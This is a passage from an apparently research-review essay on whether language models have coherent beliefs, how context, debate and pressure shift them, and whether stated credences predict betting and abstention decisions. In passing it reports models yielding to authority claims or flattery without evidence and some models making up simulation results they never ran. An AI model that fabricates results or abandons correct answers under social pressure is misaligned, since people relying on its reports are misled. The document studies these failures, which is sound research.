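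Current frontier models often violated the law of total probability in this way, and the combined estimates often matched human data better than the direct ones. Wolf and colleagues call this the "macro fallacy". They conclude that the models have information about the subgroups but don't reliably use it when estimating the whole. This supports the idea that a model can hold beliefs it has never combined, at least for this kind of question. Potash's results may differ because a model can learn about men and women from its training text but has to infer an invented newspaper's reliability from a few records.

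An earlier study, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), shows why agreement between a group's answers and the combined answers of its subgroups can mislead. Models answered opinion questions as people of a given sex, then as people whose race, education and religion were also specified. On abortion, the combined answers clearly depended on how detailed the descriptions were. If every subgroup gives the same answer, any way of combining them gives that answer too, and this is probably why the answers on immigration agreed better. The models gave similar answers there regardless of the person described.

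The study also asked models the questions without assigning a persona. A mismatch with those answers isn't necessarily incoherent, because the Assistant's opinion on abortion needn't match the population's average opinion.

A model can even do better by departing from what its own probabilities imply. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) studied how models revise their probabilities when they receive evidence. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and then sees evidence that it considers three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' theorem requires it to move to 0.75, but it may move only to 0.6. Chen and colleagues call their measure of such departures the information processing gap.

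Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to make the model use a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the final task than calculating exactly from the model's own probabilities. In the example, 0.6 might be a good answer because "three times as likely" was an overestimate. Coherence is therefore a poor substitute for accuracy, and forcing a model to be coherent could make its answers worse.

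### How the model gives its number

Part of the incoherence comes from how the experimenter gets a number out of the model, because different measures of probability needn't agree. *Probability Contracts* (2026) points out that software uses the name "probability" for next-token probabilities, the likelihoods of exact strings and percentages written as text.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared two of these methods on the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that answers each question with a probability instead of text. They used 160 short texts, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. In one set, each text was a pair of sentences, and the labels described whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. They asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it didn't.

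The table shows how far the two probabilities were from summing to 1 on average, and how often, out of 480 pairs, a system gave both statements more than 0.5 or both less than 0.5.

| System | Average distance from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, next-token probability | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen's next-token probabilities tended to be low for both a statement and its negation, while its written probabilities tended to be high for both. For the label "entailment", the next-token method gave an average probability of 0.11 to the statement that the label applied and 0.42 to the statement that it didn't. The same weights produced both sets of probabilities, so at least one method must be a bad guide to whatever credences the model has. Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly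 due to the method.

Jev was more coherent, but its deviations were about five times what its small variation between identical requests could explain. The probabilities it gave to the three labels summed to 1.14 on average. A pull towards 0.5 explains some of this. Single labels averaged 0.380 instead of the coherent 0.333, and "either of the other two" averaged 0.624 instead of 0.667. But the same pull should also have lowered "not this label" below 0.667, and it averaged 0.674.

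Each question had only one wording, so some of the apparent incoherence may be sensitivity to wording. When exactly one of three labels applies, "not this label" and "either of the other two" mean the same thing, but the probabilities Jev gave them differed by 0.060 on average. That is almost as large as the gap between 1 and the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation.

### No belief, or a poor report of one?

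A model that gives incoherent numbers may have no credences at all, have coherent credences and report them badly, or have incoherent credences and report them accurately. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows for the last possibility, noting that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution. Testing whether the numbers predict the model's decisions would help to distinguish these cases.

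Poor reporting best explains Qwen's opposite errors, and probably much of GLM's scatter. Other errors look like misunderstandings. In one of Potash's battery items, the records showed that 67.35% of slowly charged batteries had kept their capacity. But technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from an older production line, which did better under slow charging than other batteries did. Potash asked how likely a random battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, but the correct answer was 0.605. In separate conversations, it correctly gave each line's share of the batteries and its success rate, so it seems to have answered a different question from the one Potash asked.

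If we took the strict view that anything giving incoherent probabilities has no beliefs, we would have to say that people have none either. Jessica (2026), in the blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, retells an exchange in which an audience member objects to a speaker's use of "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replies that it is also unclear what people believe and whether their beliefs are consistent, and that the answers depend on how researchers ask.

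Coherent numbers don't establish that a model has a stored belief, either. GPT-6.1 Sol can't have had one about an invented textile plant. Each instance had to work out its answer from the records, so the small residuals show that the same weights reach compatible answers from the same evidence by different routes. This stability is valuable, and greater than we would expect if the model's beliefs were fragmented or its answers were noise, but good arithmetic could produce much of it.

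Models are often more coherent when they get related questions together. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports strong evidence of incoherence when models forecast one event at a time, but showing GPT-OSS-120B the whole set of events removed most of this incoherence. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the probabilities models gave in different conversations frequently violated the rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. But Jev was no more coherent when Li and colleagues sent it ten related questions in one request.

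The improvement could mean that the model already had a coherent view that isolated questions failed to bring out, or that it made its numbers consistent once it saw them side by side. To find out which, an experimenter could show a fresh instance the four answers from the worked example (0.70, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3) and ask it to correct them, as Sommer and Lombrozo let people revise their answers about whales. Other instances should see four made-up numbers with the same gap, presented as the model's own answers about the same case. If the model repairs its real answers by returning to the same probability for $X$ each time, and changes the made-up ones to match that probability, it probably already had a view of the case. If it accepts whatever numbers it sees and changes them only enough to make them add up, the repair is evidence only that it can do the arithmetic.

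## Whether added context changes beliefs only as evidence should

If a model changes its answer because the context contains new evidence, and gives that evidence the right weight, the change is rational. If it changes its answer without enough evidence, that is drift. Bayes' theorem gives the standard. For a claim $H$ and added text $c$,

$$\frac{P(H \mid c)}{P(\text{not } H \mid c)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(c \mid H)}{P(c \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

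The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the text would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. When the text is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the credence should stay the same.

Suppose Llama 3.3 70B has a credence of 0.9 in a correct exam answer. An argument against that answer should bring the credence below 0.5 only if the argument is more than nine times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. In ordinary conversation, people probably object more often to wrong answers, so some loss of confidence is reasonable. But Nikeghbal and colleagues followed every correct answer with an argument against it, so the mere appearance of an argument was no evidence of a mistake, though the model had no way of knowing this. Whether its reversals were drift therefore depends partly on what it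 could reasonably assume about where the argument came from.

### Learning from context as inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that language models treat context roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. One of its prompts gives the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then begins a third line with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early large model, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although its developers never explicitly trained it to learn from examples.

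Their explanation starts with the training documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it can identify the text as a biography. Xie and colleagues call such a hidden feature a concept. The model in effect averages its predictions over the possible concepts, much as in the mixture formula, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt better. Each example shifts the weights further, just as each mention of "celestial spheres" made an ancient writer more probable. With enough examples, one concept gets nearly all the weight, and the model seems to have learned a task even though its parameters haven't changed.

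Prompts like this differ from ordinary text, because biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top prediction still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the odd format obscures. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly and that a fairly simple random process generated that text. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial documents that fit most of these assumptions. The models learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training data. Like GPT-3, the models were sensitive to the order of the examples and sometimes did worse with a few examples than with none.

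### Why a gradual change can look sudden

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula for a model's behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, for example as a narcissist or as someone who believes life has no meaning. They then asked the model whether a new statement was something it would say, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". As the exchanges increased in number, the probability of answering in character rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off.

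They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations. To find the pattern, they averaged the model's activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and took the difference. In their account, steering changes the prior odds of the character, while examples supply evidence for it. With $N$ examples and a steering strength of $m$, the log-odds of the character have the form

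$$b + a\,m + g\,N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ represents the model's starting point and the researchers estimate the constants from its responses. When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each additional example adds less than the one before.

If $b = -5$, $g = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, with no steering, the probability of the character is 12% after 9 examples, 50% after 25 and 88% after 49. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds raises the probability after 9 examples to 50%. At temperature 0, the model's answer would flip at that point, even though the probability had been rising with each example. A sudden reversal is therefore poor evidence that a model has switched from one fragment to another.

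Bigelow and colleagues tested the fitted formula at steering strengths they had left out of the fit, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. But they used the same characters as in the fit, so we can't tell from this test whether the formula would predict a reversal in a different kind of context.

Both accounts concern what sort of text the model is reading. A model that has read ten posts from a flat-Earth forum should predict that the eleventh will call the Earth flat, but its credence that the Earth is flat should barely change. If a user then sincerely asks what shape the Earth is and the model answers as the forum would, it may have given the user a bad answer even though it correctly inferred what sort of text it was reading.

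### The martingale property

An agent shouldn't be able to predict which way it will change its mind. Someone who is sure that tomorrow morning they will be more confident of rain should already be more confident now. The martingale property is the requirement that an agent's expected future credence equal its present credence.

Researchers can test this by having a model answer the same question several times in one context. Suppose its credence in "yes", measured as the probability that its next answer will be "yes", is 0.6. If a sampled "yes" would raise that credence to 0.7 and a sampled "no" would lower it to 0.45, the expected credence is

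$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.60,$$

and the property holds. If the two later credences would be 0.8 and 0.5, the expected credence is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.68,$$

and the property fails. In that case, the second answer will be "yes" 68% of the time and the first only 60% of the time, though nothing has entered the context except the model's own random choice.

The property allows credences to change but doesn't ensure that the changes are reasonable. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 that a policy would work, and a coin toss decides which of two books it reads. The book for the policy would raise its credence to 0.8, and the book against the policy would lower it to 0.2. The expected credence is still 0.5, so the model satisfies the property, even if both books contain only slogans.

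Fabian Falck and colleagues used this test in 2024 on artificial tasks, such as continuing a series of random numbers. They found violations and concluded that language models can't in general be regarded as Bayesian. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that these tasks have limited relevance to how people use models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and another small open model on multiple-choice questions, telling each model to write one answer after another to the same question. Because the options were fixed, they could read the exact probability of each one before every answer.

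On one common-sense question, the average probabilities drifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, which becomes more informative as answers accumulate.

They acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. In the example that passes, the model's credence is 0.7 after a "yes" and 0.45 after a "no". Suppose a second answer would, on average, move the 0.7 to 0.75 and the 0.45 to 0.375. The overall average would stay at 0.60, but the property would fail whichever answer came first.

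Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's "true" belief, but their accuracy results cast doubt on this. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama chose the right option 78% of the time when they asked directly and 50% of the time when they averaged over its long list of answers. Asking for a list may have encouraged variety, since the prompt included a sample list of mixed letters, although the researchers say the models used the sample only as a guide to layout. When the researchers started the list with five answers the model had given independently to the plain question, accuracy returned to 78% and the drift shrank.

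Training the models to make their early probabilities match their later ones greatly reduced the drift. But this training doesn't depend on whether the later probabilities are right, so a model could become consistently wrong.

### How far evidence moves a model

A model may change its beliefs in the right direction but by too much or too little. Sohaib Imran and colleagues measured this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one example, a speaker says, "I prefer reading social observers", and then begins to name a favourite author. They measured how likely a model thought that preference was for a fan of Jane Austen and for a fan of Shakespeare. These two probabilities gave the expected change in the odds of the two names. They then measured the actual change after adding the sentence, using a separate instance of the model for each probability.

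They made 6,460 such comparisons for each model. The correlation between the expected and actual changes, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.66 for a Llama model with about 1 billion weights and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. The correlation rose with model size across five model families, with few exceptions.

But every model updated too little. In the largest one, from the Qwen family, the actual change in log-odds rose by only about half a unit for each unit of expected change. Evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 16 would then multiply them by about 4. The correlation doesn't measure this, because a model that always updated half as much as it should would still have a correlation of 1. The researchers don't know why the models updated too little, but suspect it is related to how improbable the evidence sentences were.

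The models tested all lacked post-training, and the largest had about 15 billion weights. A model that completes "My favourite author is" is predicting what an unknown speaker will say, so its completions may be a poor guide to how it revises its own credences about the world.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* asked models for their credences directly, using eight invented classes of protein and invented rules linking each class to laboratory test results. A model received the rules, a starting probability for each class and the results so far, and had to give updated probabilities. The correct probabilities followed exactly from Bayes' theorem.

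When they did not write out their reasoning, all five tested models assigned probabilities that differed substantially from an ideal agent's after a few results. The models also chose which test to run next, so their errors could lead to worse choices later. By the end, the probability they gave the correct class was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal agent's.

Reasoning removed most of the error. The three models that could reason came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, did as well as the ideal agent. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

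In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula, so the model had to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly with reasoning alone. Models in this situation recognised that they needed a simulation but sometimes made up its results. When Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the ideal agent.

The researchers also had models play Twenty Questions, in which the rules don't determine the right probabilities. They tested whether a model's credence in each animal after several answers agreed with its own judgments of how well each answer fit that animal. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

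A separate test used forecasts of real events, such as whether a new film would get a rating of at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. A model that gives this a probability of 0.3 can't coherently give less than 0.3 to a rating of at least 90%. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, almost every model broke each tested rule of probability in more than half of the cases. When they asked the questions in a single dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 cases and Gemma-4-31B in one. The researchers conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't keep a lasting view across conversations.

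### Ten rounds of debate

The instructions in the protein task specify what counts as evidence, which conversations and books rarely do. Geng and colleagues asked models for their positions before and after a debate or a reading task. In each debate, two models spent ten rounds arguing opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to fulfill a request that one had accepted and the other had refused as unsafe. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure before answering 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

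The table shows the percentage of positions that changed. For actions, another model judged which position the first model's choice of tool or option implied.

| Model | Debate: stated position | Debate: action | Reading: stated position | Reading: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
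| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

Actions clearly changed too, but not always to the same extent. In debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions much more often than its stated positions, while DeepSeek did the opposite. The two kinds of change align according to the paper's summary, but are partly misaligned according to its results section, which fits the table better. Grok 4's totals were similar, but its actions and stated positions may have changed on different questions. In a version where one model tried to persuade the other, stated positions changed in the early rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

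Some of these changes may have been rational. In a debate about a moral dilemma, GPT-5 may have met a good argument it hadn't considered, and nobody measured how much that argument should have changed its view. Other changes may have been random, since sampling alone can change an answer when someone asks the same question twice.

Geng and colleagues came closest to separating evidence from framing when they removed the sentences most relevant to each survey question. Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time after reading conservative texts with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. This test used only six texts and ten questions, and these can't have been typical, since Grok 4 changed its position 27.2% of the time overall. The researchers conclude that the shifts came mainly from the texts' broader framing.

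The evidence for this conclusion is weak. A text of 80,000 words might have 4,000 sentences, so removing 200 would leave 95% of them, including much of the argument. With progressive texts, Grok 4 changed its position 73.3% of the time after ten sentences were removed and 53.4% after 200 were removed, so relevant sentences may have mattered there. With conservative texts, it changed its position 76.7% of the time when shown only the ten most relevant sentences, so the rest of the text was apparently unnecessary.

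Conservative texts moved the models' answers more than progressive ones did, but this doesn't mean they were more persuasive. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to only 21.6% of the survey questions, so it had far more room to move in that direction.

### Evidence, corrections and noise

An experimenter can say exactly when a belief should change only if the evidence determines the right answer. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, built two settings where it does. In one, a model has to work out a hidden rule about groups of three numbers, and in the other, it has to find a fault in an electrical circuit. After each turn, the model must list every possibility that still fits the evidence, and a program checks the list.

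Suppose the rule is either "the numbers ascend" or "the sum is greater than 10". The model learns that (3, 8, 1) breaks the rule. The sum is 12, so only "ascend" remains. A model can then go wrong in three ways:

- It learns that (4, 5, 6) follows the rule. Both rules allow this, so its answer should stay the same, but it changes.
- The experimenter corrects an earlier mistake and says that (3, 8, 1) follows the rule. The model should now switch to the sum rule, but doesn't.
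- Someone who claims authority insists on a different rule without offering any evidence, and the model gives in.

In the rule game, Qwen3.5-9B failed 47% of tests of the first kind, 60% of the second and 83.7% of the third. The researchers ran each test three times and counted it as a failure if any run failed, so these rates are higher than the failure rates for single runs. If all the tests were equally hard and the runs independent, a rate of 47% would mean that about 19% of single runs failed. Three larger models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, had error rates between 20% and 46.7% in a small pilot study of the rule game with irrelevant text added.

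Telling Qwen3.5-9B to recheck all the evidence and ignore irrelevant remarks didn't reliably help, and it raised the rate of missed corrections in the rule game from 60% to 69%. Training the model with rewards for listing the right possibilities was far more effective, reducing its three failure rates to 6%, 8% and 18.6%. The training included no irrelevant remarks, so the model seems to have learned something general about following the evidence.

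Some of the failures may not have been changes of belief. When the researchers asked a model to rank the possibilities, it sometimes ranked a correct one first but left it out of its answer.

Of the three kinds of irrelevant remark (claims of authority, flattery, and emotional or time pressure), claims of authority caused the most trouble. The game is designed so that an authority's word is not evidence, but outside the game an electrician's opinion about a circuit often is good evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to ignore such remarks might also ignore legitimate feedback.

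### Predicting which beliefs will give way

Three of the studies used a model's responses in some contexts to predict its responses in others. Bigelow and colleagues predicted responses at new steering strengths. Imran and colleagues calculated expected updates from probabilities they had measured separately, and for their largest models these predictions got the direction of the change right about three-quarters of the time. Because the predictions were not fitted to the changes themselves, this is good evidence that a response profile helps predict a model's other responses, though only for sentences that plainly bear on the question.

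In the third study, *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested which facts a model will keep under pressure. They found 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model reliably named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 when asked without added context. It switched to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the conversation agreed on him, which its earlier consistency had not predicted.

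Answers to related questions were more informative. For each fact, the researchers wrote about eight neighbouring questions, for example about the same person's career. They multiplied the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours. A fact that the model always gets right, with three neighbours that it gets right 100%, 80% and 10% of the time, scores

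$$1 \times (1 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} \approx 0.43.$$

Further tests used only facts that a model had always answered correctly. When other speakers misled the four models tested, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 percentage points for the highest-scoring facts and by 23 to 29 points for the lowest-scoring ones. On average, the score therefore predicted which beliefs would change, although even the highest-scoring ones often did.

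*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) made a similar prediction from the model's internal activations. It used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations to tell true statements from false ones, in this case with a third category for statements that are neither. A belief's stability is the share of other claims the model doesn't reject that leave the belief above a threshold when the model takes them as given. For example, if "Oslo is in Norway" stays above the threshold given 880 of 1,000 such claims, its stability is 0.88.

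A model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable, and it would be reasonable for its confidence to fall when the context includes the claim that Oslo is in Sweden. But most claims about where different cities are have no bearing on each other, so if the model's confidence in a belief often falls below the threshold, the model is probably responding to irrelevant context, unless the probe is unreliable.

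Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models on cities, medicines and definitions of words. They paired beliefs that a model held with similar confidence but different stability, then challenged each belief three times in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, typically one to three percentage points per challenge. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. Their measure counted movement in either direction, so a belief that became stronger after a challenge also counted as moving.

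The effect is fairly consistent in direction but too small and uncertain to predict whether a model will abandon a particular answer. High stability isn't always good, since a model can also hold a false belief through every correction.

It is also unclear whether a model that changes its stated positions easily in one kind of context will do so in another. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5 changed more than twice as many of its positions as Claude Sonnet 4 did in debate, but fewer than Claude did after reading. The two tasks used different questions, which may explain part of the reversal.

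## Whether stated beliefs predict decisions

Suppose a model says that an event has a 60% chance of happening, then refuses a bet that wins 2 points if it happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't. For an agent with credence $p$, the expected value of this bet is

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above 1/3. At 0.6, the expected gain is 0.8 points. The refusal suggests that the model's real credence is below 1/3, or that it isn't simply trying to win points.

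Risk aversion could explain refusing, but only if losing 1 point mattered more than one and a half times as much as winning 2. For a person with logarithmic utility, a common way to represent caution, this is true only if the point is more than about three-quarters of everything they own. It's hard to see why an imaginary point would matter that much to a model.

The model might also have misread the instructions. If it reversed the odds, so that it stood to win 1 or lose 2, the break-even credence would be 2/3, and refusing at 60% would be correct. Or it may have learned in post-training to discourage gambling, whatever the odds.

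An experimenter can narrow this down by offering the other side of the bet, which wins 1 point if the event doesn't happen and loses 2 if it does. That bet is attractive only to someone whose credence in the event is below 1/3. A merely cautious model will refuse both sides, but one that accepts the second is acting against its own forecast.

### Betting against one's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (first released as *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*), had seven models choose which side of a bet to take. They began with a simple case, a market that put the chance of heads on a fair coin at 0.25, so a ticket that paid $1 on heads cost 25 cents. A bettor with $100 who wants the most money on average should spend all of it on heads, and one with logarithmic utility should spend a third. GPT-4o and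 two Gemini 2.5 models made the best possible bet in every version. Only the small Gemma 2 9B ever chose the wrong side.

The researchers then used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They asked a model for its credence, then in a separate prompt gave it the market's probability and told it to bet according to its own estimate. No model bet on the side its credence favoured in more than 79% of cases, and the GPT models bet against their own credence more than half the time.

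Neither caution nor learning from the market can explain these mismatches. A cautious bettor stakes less money, but on the same side. A model that gives the revenue question 0.7 and then sees the market's 0.454 might reasonably drop to 0.55, but it should still bet on "Yes". Random error would pull the rate of matching bets towards 50%, not below it, so the GPT models' lower rates suggest a systematic cause. These models' choice of side also hardly changed with the utility function. One possible cause is a tendency to bet on "Yes", which would contradict a model's credence whenever that credence is lower than the market's. The sample prompt in the paper includes a worked example that ends in a bet on "Yes", which may have encouraged this tendency.

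In a second experiment, the models could answer a trivia question or call a search tool that they knew to be reliable. They searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and confidence measure, confidence and searching were almost unrelated.

In a third experiment, Pal and colleagues told the models that their answers were wrong. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and checked whether the models defended the more confident ones more often. A score of +1 means that the models defended each group more often than the next less confident one, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44.

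The score depended on how the researchers measured confidence. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored +0.64 when confidence was the share of 100 repeated answers that agreed with the first, and −0.89 when it was the probability of the token "T" after a question about whether the answer was true. Both calculations used the same responses to challenges, so at least one of these measures poorly reflects whatever made the model keep its answer.

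Pal and colleagues find it plausible that poor measures cause part of the gap, and that models may have no fixed internal confidence to measure. They also looked at calibration, meaning whether claims a model gives a 70% chance, for example, turn out true about 70% of the time. Better-calibrated models were only slightly more likely to act on their confidence (the average correlation was 0.17), though this estimate is rough because the study covered few models. Good calibration doesn't guarantee acting on confidence, since a forecaster with excellent forecasts may still ignore them when betting.

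### Deciding whether to answer

A simpler decision is whether to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $k$ points, and abstaining earns nothing. A model should answer only if its credence in its answer is above $k/(k+1)$. With a credence of 0.8, it should answer if $k$ is 1 but abstain if $k$ is 9.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was informative, but that they mostly kept answering even when mistakes were heavily penalized. They lost far more than they would have if they had used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

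Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer questions, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give each answer to a user or abstain. The models' stated confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right.

A model's stated confidence can predict its decisions even if the model ignores the stakes. For example, if a model answers whenever its confidence is above 0.3, its decisions are easy to predict from its confidence. But if a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and abstaining scores 0, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.9.

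The size of a model's bet can also indicate how likely its prediction is to be right. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot study, models bet a fictional currency on their predictions. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, and those with tiny stakes were much less reliable. The coins were worthless, so this doesn't show that the models wanted to win them, but telling the models to maximise their coins was enough to make the size of their bets informative.

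### When a stated credence is the one an agent acts on

All these tests assume the experimenter knows what the model is trying to achieve. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues propose two conditions that don't require this knowledge.

The first requirement is that the stated credence must reflect all the relevant information the model has. Once we know the credence, we should learn nothing more about the truth from the model's action. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model used information that it left out of its stated 30%.

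Risk aversion can't explain a failure of this kind, although it could explain refusing the bet. A cautious model might require a credence of 0.8 before diagnosing anyone, but it would still make the same decision for any two patients whose diagnoses it gave the same credence.

The second condition is that a higher credence must shift the model's choices towards actions that are better if the claim is true. Let $q_a(p)$ be how often the model chooses action $a$ when its stated credence is $p$, and let $d_a$ be how much more valuable that action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Then the sum

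$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a$$

must never fall as $p$ rises. For example, let $d_a$ be 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 0 for ruling the disease out. If the model chooses these 10%, 20% and 70% of the time at a credence of 0.2, the sum is 0.20. If it chooses them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time at a credence of 0.6, the sum is 0.70, so the condition holds. The experimenter doesn't know the real values of $d_a$, so the model passes if any set of values makes the sum rise.

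Neither condition is enough alone. A model that states random numbers and acts at random satisfies the first, because its actions contain no information. Yamin and colleagues prove that both conditions hold exactly when some roughly rational agent could sincerely hold the stated credences and behave as the model does. Passing therefore means that the test failed to refute the model's stated beliefs. It doesn't prove that the model holds them, since a sufficiently clever liar could also pass.

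The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and children's fever and crying. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a strict test of the first condition. To measure the size of these failures, the researchers predicted each diagnosis from the model's stated credence, then added the model's action as a second predictor. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. Nine combinations clearly satisfied the second condition, six were borderline, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it.

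The researchers describe the failures as small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but on heart disease, knowing DeepSeek's action reduced the error by 22%.

Some of these failures may be harmless. If a model has credences of 0.27 and 0.33 in two cases but reports both as 0.3, its actions will still reflect the difference. Random error in the reports can also cause such failures. The researchers asked for the credence and the action in separate conversations, so each is a noisy measure of the model's judgment of the case. Two noisy measures usually predict the truth better than one.

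A model that acts on its credences may not have coherent ones. When Yamin and colleagues checked the same models against the law of total probability, the models that had done well on decisions didn't necessarily do well on this test.

### Sixteen questions about one case

Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's answers about a case from a single hidden credence $z$. To allow for noise, they treated every answer, including a stated probability, as an imperfect sign of $z$. Their nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. In the medical cases, the models decided whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. In Werewolf, they decided whether to vote a player out. In the social science cases, they decided which of two versions of a survey experiment to test further.

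Each case had 16 prompts. Three asked the model how likely the claim was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among ranges. Another asked for a plain decision. The other 12 gave the model a rule for deciding, in three forms that should lead to the same choices.

| Bet: points won (1 point lost otherwise) | Rule: act if the probability is at least | Costs: a miss is worse than a false alarm by a factor of |
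|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 4 |
| 9 | 10% | 9 |
| 19 | 5% | 19 |

The first row is the bet from the start of this section. A bet that wins $r$ points or loses 1 point breaks even at a credence of $1/(r+1)$.

In their formula, a model is equally likely to say yes or no to prompt $j$ when

$$\operatorname{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j / \beta_j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are that prompt's two adjustable numbers. Each prompt therefore has its own threshold, which the researchers estimate from the model's choices. To keep $z$ on the scale of a probability, they assume that the model's numerical reports average out to $z$.

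The researchers estimated the thresholds on most of the cases. In the remaining cases, they used the three probability reports to predict the 13 decisions, and the decisions to predict the reports. The strongest models' answers were the easiest to predict, and these models came close to saying yes whenever $z$ was above a fixed threshold. The weakest models' decisions were only loosely related to $z$.

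### Predicting a kind of decision nobody has seen

A separate threshold for each prompt can absorb a lot of odd behaviour. To predict responses to a new kind of prompt, Smolin and Wilder had to assume that the model follows the threshold $\tau$ in its instructions:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)].$$

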